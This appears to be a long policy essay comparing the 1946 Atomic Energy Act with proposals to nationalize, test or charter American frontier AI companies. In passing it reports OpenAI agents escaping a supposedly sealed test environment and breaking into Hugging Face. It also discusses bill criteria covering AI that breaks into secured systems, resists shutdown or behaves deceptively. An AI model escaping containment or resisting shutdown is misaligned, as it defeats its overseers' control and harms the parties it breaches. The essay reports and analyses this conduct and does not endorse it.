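The two countries signed a new agreement on July 3, 1958, the day after the amendment became law. Under the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), each side would share weapon data that the other needed to improve its designs, and the Americans would sell Britain a complete submarine reactor. The Prime Minister told Parliament that American law still barred the transfer of complete weapons, according to Hansard. The agreement remains in force, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024)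 counts ten amendments, the latest in 2024.

Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake, according to the historian John Baylis. The 1958 condition had some logic, because helping a country that already has the bomb does not create another nuclear power. But it meant an ally could get American help with weapons only after building them without it.

### The Baruch Plan

The international safeguards that section 10 required never came. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented Truman at a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The authority would send inspectors into every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors while the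 Americans still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, which would have meant the Americans disarming before anyone could check on the Soviets. It also objected, according to FutureLearn, that the United States and Western Europe dominated the United Nations. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council stood in its way.

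### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* judged that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and most probable by mid-1953. According to a CIA history, analysts last repeated this forecast on August 24, 1949. Five days later the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan, ten months before the earliest date they had thought possible.

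The United States found out about the Soviet test only because officials such as Lewis Strauss, who feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", had pressed for a system to detect tests. The system had been running routinely only since that spring, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA's analysts had treated the Soviet nuclear program as a marginal part of their work.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, came to the United States with the British scientists and worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also gave the Soviets information from Los Alamos. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, reported to them on atomic policy.

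Most of this happened before the AEC existed, under Army security rules that were already strict. By the time the Act banned exchange with the British, Fuchs had returned to Britain with what he knew, and he kept spying there.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which supports his estimate. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven.

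A shortage of uranium and production plants probably held the Soviets back more than a lack of knowledge did. General Groves had expected them to need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought they had little uranium, but they found it in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe they occupied. Even with Fuchs's description of the bomb, they still had to make the plutonium. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that trouble with the production reactor delayed the first Soviet test by eighteen months.

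The next American lead was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* dates the first Soviet thermonuclear test to August 1953, nine months after the American one. But the Soviet device was a weaker design, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until November 1955.

### Chinese and European AI developers

American law covered the whole atomic industry in 1946, but an American AI monopoly would have foreign competitors from the start. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Europe has fewer, but the French company Mistral trains its own models and has published the weights of many of them.

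Measures of the gap between American and Chinese models vary a lot. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

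*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap in March between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means very little because these ratings have no natural zero. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means the American model would win about 56 percent of the votes between the two.

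Time is a more useful measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* finds that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. The two estimates probably rest on much of the same data, so they don't confirm each other. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months as chip export controls and defenses against copying take effect.

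| Technology | Follower | Time behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Soviet Union | 4 years |
| Fission bomb | Britain | 7 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | 3 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | Britain | 5 years |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | China | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill being tested. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyberattack and cyberdefense, skills that matter more to a government worried about security.

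### Copying from the leader

Part of China's progress depends on American models. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. Distillation from American models cuts that lead by about half.

If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, and the relationship holds at larger ratios, 100 times the compute would give a lead of only about 22 months. Each further month of lead therefore takes more additional compute than the last.

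Distillation is only one way for Chinese developers to follow American companies. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The developers can also use methods that American companies have already shown to work, read their blog posts, buy similar training data, smuggle chips, or steal secrets and weights.

The public evidence of copying consists mostly of accusations from interested parties. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Moonshot is accused of doing the same and of training partly on restricted American chips in other countries, such as Thailand. China's embassy called these claims entirely unfounded.

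Fuchs needed a job at Los Alamos to learn how the bomb worked, but a rival can collect an AI model's answers and train its own model on them using only customer accounts, sometimes thousands of them. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but any model they sell access to will still give useful answers to some of the people copying it.

### What a monopoly limited to the United States could hold

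A state monopoly could close this route by refusing to sell access to its best models. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. It estimates that without any such help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. A monopoly might therefore roughly double the lead, if the state developed models as fast as private companies do now and protected the weights from spies.

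American businesses would lose the best models too, and some already use Chinese ones. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase run them on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Washington could ban Chinese models, but a ban would not bind foreign companies.

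Allies would be a harder problem than they were in 1946. The June 2026 export ban on two Anthropic models applied to Britons and Canadians as well as Chinese, much as section 10 of the 1946 Act had. Britain responded to section 10 by building its own bomb, but a country shut out of American AI today could download a Chinese model. Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have leverage, as Britain did with its uranium, because the chip supply depends on them.

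At best, a monopoly confined to the United States might hold a lead of about a year. That would be long enough to test a new model thoroughly and fix some of its faults before a rival had one as capable. It would probably be too short to negotiate international controls, which the United States failed to do between 1946 and 1949, when it had the only atomic bombs.

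## Taking over what the state built and what private firms built

Before an American AI monopoly could hold any lead, the government would have to acquire the industry. Many critics think the comparison with 1946 fails here, because Congress mostly kept an industry the government already owned, whereas private companies built frontier AI with private money. On this view, the 1946 Act is a poor guide to taking an industry from its owners. Mint's opinion piece *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two cases "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project.

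### What section 9 transferred

Section 9 required the President to transfer to the AEC "all interests owned by the United States" in fissile material, weapons and their parts, production plants, research facilities, technical data, patents and contracts. He could also transfer anything else that belonged to the Manhattan Project. Truman made the transfer by executive order on December 31, 1946.

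The AEC paid nothing for the plants because it received them from another part of the government. Section 9 provided only for payments to states and localities, which could not tax AEC property. The AEC could compensate them for the lost taxes, but normally only up to the amount the property would have owed in its condition when the government acquired it, so a county that lost farmland to a reactor site could expect only the taxes due on a farm.

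In 1942 and 1943 the Army condemned private land to create the Oak Ridge and Hanford sites. It moved out about 3,000 people in Tennessee and 1,500 in Washington State, some with only weeks' notice. Many owners challenged the price in court. But the Army had taken farms and small towns, and the government built the valuable plants itself. Mint's claim that the government started the work is slightly wrong, since private foundations had paid for most American fission research before 1940. The sums were tiny, though, so the critics are right about the plants.

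### Private interests in 1946

The Act did affect some private property. Mining companies held uranium claims in the American West, and when Congress reserved the uranium on public land, it respected valid existing claims. It also barred anyone who had learned from confidential bomb project information where uranium lay from profiting by claims staked afterwards, evidently because it worried that insiders would try. Patent holders such as Fermi's group lost rights and waited years for payment.

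Companies that hoped to build a nuclear power industry lost less. In 1946 General Electric had no reactors to sell and no customers for them, so the Act delayed its plans but did not take away an existing business.

Canada went further in January 1944, when its government took over Eldorado, a company with public shareholders that mined and refined uranium for the Manhattan Project, and paid the shareholders $1.35 a share. The takeover is a precedent from the atomic industry for nationalizing a private company, but it is Canadian and the company was small.

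### Who paid for frontier AI

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It published them in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the financial regulator on October 26. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Regulators require audits of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of half-year ones, so the 2026 figures are probably unaudited.

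Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the same six months. About $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that involved no cash. Anthropic had raised money through notes and similar contracts that investors can exchange for shares, and when its valuation rose, it had to record the increase in what it owed them. The loss from running the business was $693 million.

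Anthropic spent about $33.6 billion on running costs between the start of 2023 and June 2026, based on its revenue and operating losses. That is nearly as much as the whole Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, or roughly $37 billion in today's money. Anthropic's customers covered about $21.3 billion of its costs, and investors and lenders covered the rest.

These customers are the biggest difference from 1946. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Five of them supplied about a quarter of the revenue. The atomic industry had one customer for its main product. Its civilian trade began on August 2, 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, when Oak Ridge shipped a few hundred dollars' worth of radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St. Louis.

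Anthropic now has public shareholders too. According to a personal newsletter, *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty* (Goble, 2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18. That comes to about $81 billion, more than twice the Manhattan Project's cost. The company's value is less certain. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported in late October that some investors had cut their estimate from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

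Other companies also depend on Anthropic. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), from a small news site, adds up the compute contracts named in the filing to roughly $637 billion, with suppliers that include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The total is the site's own and is higher than the $518 billion reported earlier, perhaps because the two counts include different contracts.

A takeover would have to cover other companies besides Anthropic. The historian Niall Ferguson counts around five American firms in the AI race (Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*).

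| | Atomic industry, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The federal government, after small early grants from foundations | Customers, shareholders and lenders |
| Sum in today's dollars | About $37 billion | About $33.6 billion in running costs at Anthropic alone, 2023 to June 2026 (2026 part probably unaudited) |
| Customers | One, the US government | More than 11,900 that each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year |
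| Civilian revenue | Almost none | $16.3 billion at Anthropic in six months (probably unaudited) |
| Where the expertise sat | Mostly with contractors and universities that the government paid | With the companies' own staff |
| Firms | One owner and a handful of main contractors | Around five leading American companies |

The nuclear and AI industries are most alike in expertise, since private companies employed many of the nuclear experts in 1946 and employ many AI experts today. But in 1946 the government owned everything the nuclear experts worked with.

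### Public money behind AI

Frontier AI is less purely private than the critics suggest. Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* (2026) traces the internet and satellite positioning to Cold War military spending. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency also supported AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In the 1990s scientists at Livermore and Sandia, two laboratories that the AEC founded, did early work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing method that ASML's machines now use for the most advanced chips. A group of companies led by Intel then paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue, and by then it would have been hard to say whose technology it was.

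But public funding did not make the government an owner. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, nearly the opposite of Bush's wartime patent policy, lets universities and small businesses keep inventions they make with federal grants. The government gets a free license for its own use and can, in limited cases, force the owner to license others, though no agency used that power for decades. In 1946 the state could keep the atomic industry because its contracts had already made it the owner, but nothing comparable binds AI companies.

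The government can still write such terms into new deals. In August 2025 it converted about $9 billion of promised support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10 percent, and it may soon ask AI companies for the same. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that AI boosters compare their data centers to the Manhattan Project when they argue for government support. They rarely mention that DuPont gave up its patents and all but a dollar of profit in return for its government money.

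### Whether the Act is a precedent for taking

The critics' conclusion describes what happened in 1946 better than it describes the law. Under the Act, the AEC owned fissile material whoever had made it, and section 6 banned private atomic weapons. Congress chose these rules because of what the material could do. If a company had built an enrichment plant with its own money in 1944, the Act would have let the AEC take the plant and pay for it. Because no company had done this, the Act gives no evidence of how well a takeover would have worked, or of whether Congress would have passed the bill over the objections of a rich and popular industry.

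Other American cases fill part of this gap. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 because they could not cope with wartime traffic. Congress promised the owners an annual payment based on their average income over the previous three years, and the government returned the railroads in March 1920. The railroads were working companies with many customers, so their seizure resembles a government takeover of AI companies more than the 1946 Act does. However, the government never claimed to own the railroads and always meant to give them back.

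The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which David Lilienthal ran before he joined the AEC, is another possible model. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* how Wilson's government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River to make explosives, and how Congress later refused to sell them to Henry Ford. The TVA began with this public property, but it also grew at the expense of private companies. In 1939, after years of lawsuits and competition from cheap public electricity, the owner of Tennessee's main private power company sold its electric business to the TVA and local governments for nearly $80 million. A government could try the same with AI by building a state laboratory first and buying private ones later, but the state laboratory would need to be good enough to take their customers.

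### Danger as the reason for public ownership

Supporters of nationalization reply to critics that it doesn't matter who built AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave in the hands of oligarchs. He mocks Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as if this permitted a smaller massacre. This criticism is unfair, since any rule for blocking products needs a threshold and other laws would still apply to models below it, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. If a private company had built the atomic bomb, few people would have thought its investment a good reason to let it keep the weapons.

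a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, from the newsletter of Marc Andreessen's investment firm, explores that possibility. In its story, a company called McBombalds develops the atomic bomb with Oppenheimer as an executive. It offers bombs that disarm themselves near cities, but keeps its own arsenal without that restriction and asks the public to trust it. The newsletter says the right response is "not obvious", and that if Anthropic is right about the dangers of AI, the country is already in this situation.

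The response to the bomb seems more obvious than the newsletter suggests. The government would take the weapons, pay for them and forbid the company to make more, much as the 1946 Act provides. It would have no reason to take over McBombalds' harmless products. AI is harder because the same model writes office software and looks for weaknesses in computer networks, so the government can't take the dangerous part and leave the rest. It could restrict dangerous uses, require licenses or demand better security without taking the company from its owners.

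*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a critique of nuclear comparisons, provides some of the best evidence for public control. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, and Congress can impeach one. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could harm millions of people, but answers to investors. Gibbons does not recommend public ownership, but she wants oversight and rules that cover every company.

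Government ownership would move these decisions to elected officials, but would not guarantee that they were made more carefully. Gibbons describes how, after Anthropic refused to give way over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk," which the courts found unlawful. Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the government did, and could not have refused if the government had owned the model.

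### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

The argument about ownership is part of a wider argument about whether the nuclear comparison is useful at all. According to Gibbons, the comparison now dominates the debate. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

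The comparison fits the people involved fairly well. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) reads a history of the bomb to learn why scientists kept building something they thought could wipe out humanity, and finds reasons that sound "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. Ferguson thinks AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilized the Cold War. Neither argument requires the government to own anything. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties covering their own weapons, and those treaties are a precedent for dealing with China, whoever owns the American AI companies.

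Gibbons finds a sharper difference in surety, the military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear states lock their weapons away, while AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. She cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company had believed was sealed. A state monopoly would not by itself prevent such escapes, because a state laboratory would also have to test its agents.

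An essay in *Foreign Affairs* also argues against the analogy, according to a Russian summary, Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. The essay reportedly argues that people who make the comparison credit nuclear controls with successes that experts still dispute, and that AI has had no shock like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The second point matters for the 1946 Act because Congress passed it within a year of the bombing.

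Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks such analogies are comforting because people know that the story ended without a nuclear war. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that the main difference is economic, since investors and borrowed money now drive the dangerous technology. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. This is a good argument that stopping AI would be harder than stopping the bomb. It is less relevant to nationalization, because a government that bought the companies at a fair price could keep them running.

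Others reject the comparison because most technologies with military uses stayed private. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, points to electricity, steel, computing and the internet, for which the government is mostly a customer. A reader replied that these industries lack a single hard step that a state could guard, whereas AI has one in its expensive training runs and stealable weights. Whether such a step exists is the right question, but falling training costs make AI's hard step easier every year.

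The analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It gives writers a vocabulary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction to rivals who could sabotage each other's AI projects. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international ownership. Hatz describes both uses but also reports the warning that there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to see which policies mattered. The 1946 Act can widen the range of options people consider, but that does not make it a good model for any of them.

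### Cost, capacity and fairness

The complaint that private firms built AI combines separate objections, and each has a different answer.

The objection from cost is that taxpayers would have to buy what the government got for nothing in 1946. Delay has raised the price greatly. In the spring of 2023 investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, less than a three-hundredth of the recent $1.5 trillion estimate. But the government would get a valuable business in return, and if it went on selling the models, much of the money could come back. If it locked the models away, the country would lose most of what it had paid for, and suppliers and customers would lose too. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to the nationalization that people who fear AI want than to nationalization that would share out the profits.

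Buying shares would cost less but might not give the government control. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board. A government with half of the ordinary shares could still be outvoted every time.

One objection to a government takeover of AI companies is that the government lacks the capacity to run them well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Poneman noted in 2024 that the Energy Department's laboratories had three of the world's fastest supercomputers. Together they contain roughly 145,000 processors of the kind used for AI, whereas xAI's training clusters have hundreds of thousands, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

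A takeover would bring in the companies' machines, but keeping the people would be harder. Goble warns that whoever seizes a company gets the building while the staff walk out. Something like this happened to the atomic program, even though the state owned everything. Oppenheimer and many other leading scientists left Los Alamos soon after the war. The AEC relied on its contractors to rebuild, and an AI agency could similarly pay the old company's managers to stay. But rival employers would bid for them, which was not a problem at Hanford.

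Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, raises another problem of capacity in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that officials who owned AI would have to decide which companies and technical methods to support. He applies this both to "hard" nationalization, meaning outright state ownership, and to "soft" forms such as buying shares or taking part of the profits. The argument is strong against a single state laboratory, which would have no competitors to learn from, but weaker against a small non-voting stake, which leaves technical decisions with the company. Thierer prefers taxes and general regulation. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, likewise wants the state to be a referee and to set up places for testing new tools.

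Some object that taking a company from the people who built it would be unfair even at the full price, because money doesn't make up for founders losing control of their work. Supporters of nationalization reply that the public paid for much of the groundwork. That is a good reason for the public to share in the profits, and Kim mentions proposals to give citizens shares without votes. It is a weaker reason for seizing the company, because grants to universities helped every AI company and many other businesses too. Some of the strongest claims also belong to private people, such as the writers who sued Anthropic for copying their books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that lawsuit, and nationalization would do nothing more for them.

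Investors who bought shares in November can't easily claim surprise if the government imposes strict rules, because the prospectus included a warning about "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". But the warning would not entitle the government to take their shares for less than they are worth. Fairness between companies matters too. If the government took over only the company it considered most dangerous and cut off outside access to its models, thousands of business customers would need a new supplier, and the company's rivals would profit.

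## Proposals to legislate AI on the pattern of the Atomic Energy Act

The main AI bills in Congress would leave the companies in private hands, even though several sponsors invoke the atomic age. Some sponsors want the Energy Department's laboratories to test models, and one congressman wants an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The boldest proposals, a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and outright seizure of the companies, come from outside Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

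### The China commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, listed AI first in its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Defense Secretary would give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in defense procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before lower-rated or unrated ones.

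Neither step would make the government an owner. The Army owned the reactors that DuPont built at Hanford, whereas under this plan a cloud company could take federal money and still own its data centers. The recommendation included no ban on competitors and no secrecy rules. It borrowed mainly the Manhattan Project's urgency and, if Congress appropriated enough money, its level of funding.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that China would notice so large a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. The wartime project could hide its sites in Tennessee and New Mexico, though not from Soviet spies, but satellites can photograph a data center. Congress has not created the program. The Genesis Mission uses the same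 wartime comparison, but it relies on companies that choose to take part.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which mentions nationalization. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a model or publish its weights without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

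The minimum fine is small for the companies it targets. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it might pay the fine rather than give up its model weights, though a court could set the fine higher.

The program would run classified tests in which expert teams try to break a model's safeguards and look for signs of deception or loss of control. A developer that had cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found, because the bill gives the department no power to refuse. Under the 1954 Act, by contrast, the AEC could not approve a reactor without "reasonable assurance" that it was safe.

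The bill mentions nationalization in a single clause. Its program would develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and these could include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would only report on these options, and Congress would need to pass another law before the government could take over a company. In 1946 Congress took over atomic energy first and had the AEC study private uses later. The bill's trigger is also vaguer than anything in the 1946 Act. Officials could argue for years about whether a model can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across most tasks, whereas a chemist can establish whether a sample is plutonium.

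The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the models the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The department would therefore have to wait for Congress whenever better training methods made the threshold out of date, whereas the AEC could add a new fissile material on its own authority.

*Review* (2025), from the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill provides no new money. It also calls the program a "de facto regulatory scheme" sure to grow into active regulation, because the department could demand information under threat of a fine. That prediction is partly fair. The bill tells the department to recommend licensing rules within 360 days, so its sponsors clearly expect more regulation. But Congress would have to enact those rules, and the program would end after seven years unless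 Congress renewed it.

Another critic, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, thinks testing before release is "not enough" and wants developers to report harmful events afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He has a good point, since users often find abilities that testers missed. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

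### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a narrower bill, limited to nuclear dangers, on July 27, 2026. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, or ATOMIC Act, would direct the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has already tested Anthropic's models, to set up a program of such tests in the national laboratories.

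The ATOMIC Act would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office. These developers would give testers secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect the developers' trade secrets. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year program.

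KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) adds that heavy use of compute could also bring a developer under the bill. It gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but this should almost certainly be 10^26 operations in total, because 10^26 per second would take about a hundred billion H100 chips.

The bill uses the 1946 Act's category of Restricted Data. KSL reports that the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model generating restricted data, helping to build a weapon, or behaving deceptively in matters involving nuclear facilities. Government testers with clearances could recognize Restricted Data that a company's own staff would miss. But telling the company that an answer was restricted would also confirm that it was correct, which weapons officials tried to avoid doing in the *Progressive* case. The company would need at least a few cleared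 employees to receive the results.

Jacobs defended the bill by saying that nobody wants another Three Mile Island. That accident came from equipment faults and operators' mistakes at a power station, so it is a poor guide to the risk that a chatbot will help someone build a bomb. Maloy argues more convincingly that the laboratories already employ the people who know which nuclear facts are dangerous, so the government would not have to build that expertise from nothing.

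The bill does not let the government block a model. Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy on military matters, told the Deseret News that the bill is "not putting guardrails" on AI and that any discussion of guardrails should start with research. When the reporter asked whether smaller companies might be the greater danger, Caprio brought up DeepSeek, which he said had asked American models millions of questions and recorded the answers. His example supports that concern, because a company that copies models this way may never spend $2 billion.

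ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House science committee at the end of July. Its sponsors and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, announced a broader AI safety bill on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

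### Khanna's agency, a pause and a charter

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in September 2026 for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses other people's reactors and has never owned one, so his proposal draws on the 1974 breakup of the AEC and hardly at all on the 1946 monopoly. The aviation comparison may suit AI better, because regulators approve an airliner's design once and then let the manufacturer build many copies, and a trained model is also one design with many copies.

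Khanna also plans a Human Control Over AI Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place, and punish company employees who released unauthorized systems or disabled safeguards.

He has also co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Section 4 of the 1946 Act also stopped private production, but the AEC kept making plutonium. The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to a moratorium than a monopoly because it does not hand AI development to the state.

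Its definition of superintelligence may be too broad or too easy to avoid. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July might already qualify. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the definition by keeping its model just short of one.

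Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington State released a plan on October 1 for federal AI charters modeled on those for banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to do business, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would come up for renewal every ten years, high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and boards would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

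Jayapal's framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Google, which owns both, would presumably have to split. This rule goes well beyond the antitrust test in section 7 of the 1946 Act, which applied only when a company asked for a license. The framework would also involve Congress in decisions about individual companies, which the 1946 Act left to the AEC. A vote on each large company every decade would give voters more say, but it would also give the companies a strong reason to finance campaigns. The framework does not define "AI company", and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

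### Seizure without payment

The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in a column on October 30, 2026, which many readers took as a proposal for a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He rejected the example of France, which a reader had told him paid industry large sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. He regards the matter as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to nationalize.

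The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the President require companies to fill government orders first and direct scarce materials to defense. The act also let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore need a new law.

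Even a new law could not easily avoid compensating owners. The 1946 Act promised just compensation for the fissile material and patents it took, because the Constitution requires it. Congress is less likely to owe compensation when it bans something than when it takes it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a state that banned alcohol owed nothing to a brewer whose building had lost most of its value. Congress might similarly outlaw private frontier models and pay little, though later courts have been more favorable to owners. But Ackerman wants the public to have the technology, and a ban would close the companies without acquiring them.

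Ackerman's better argument is that people outside the companies cannot tell whether the owners are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud to raise their share price. That is a strong reason to inspect the companies, but the government could do so without owning them. His proposal has also become harder since he made it, because Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18 and seizure without payment would now hurt ordinary investors. Ackerman admits that he mainly wants to make the American left comfortable with talk of taking industries from their owners, so the missing legal detail matters less to him than it would to a legislator.

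### Bills that leave ownership alone

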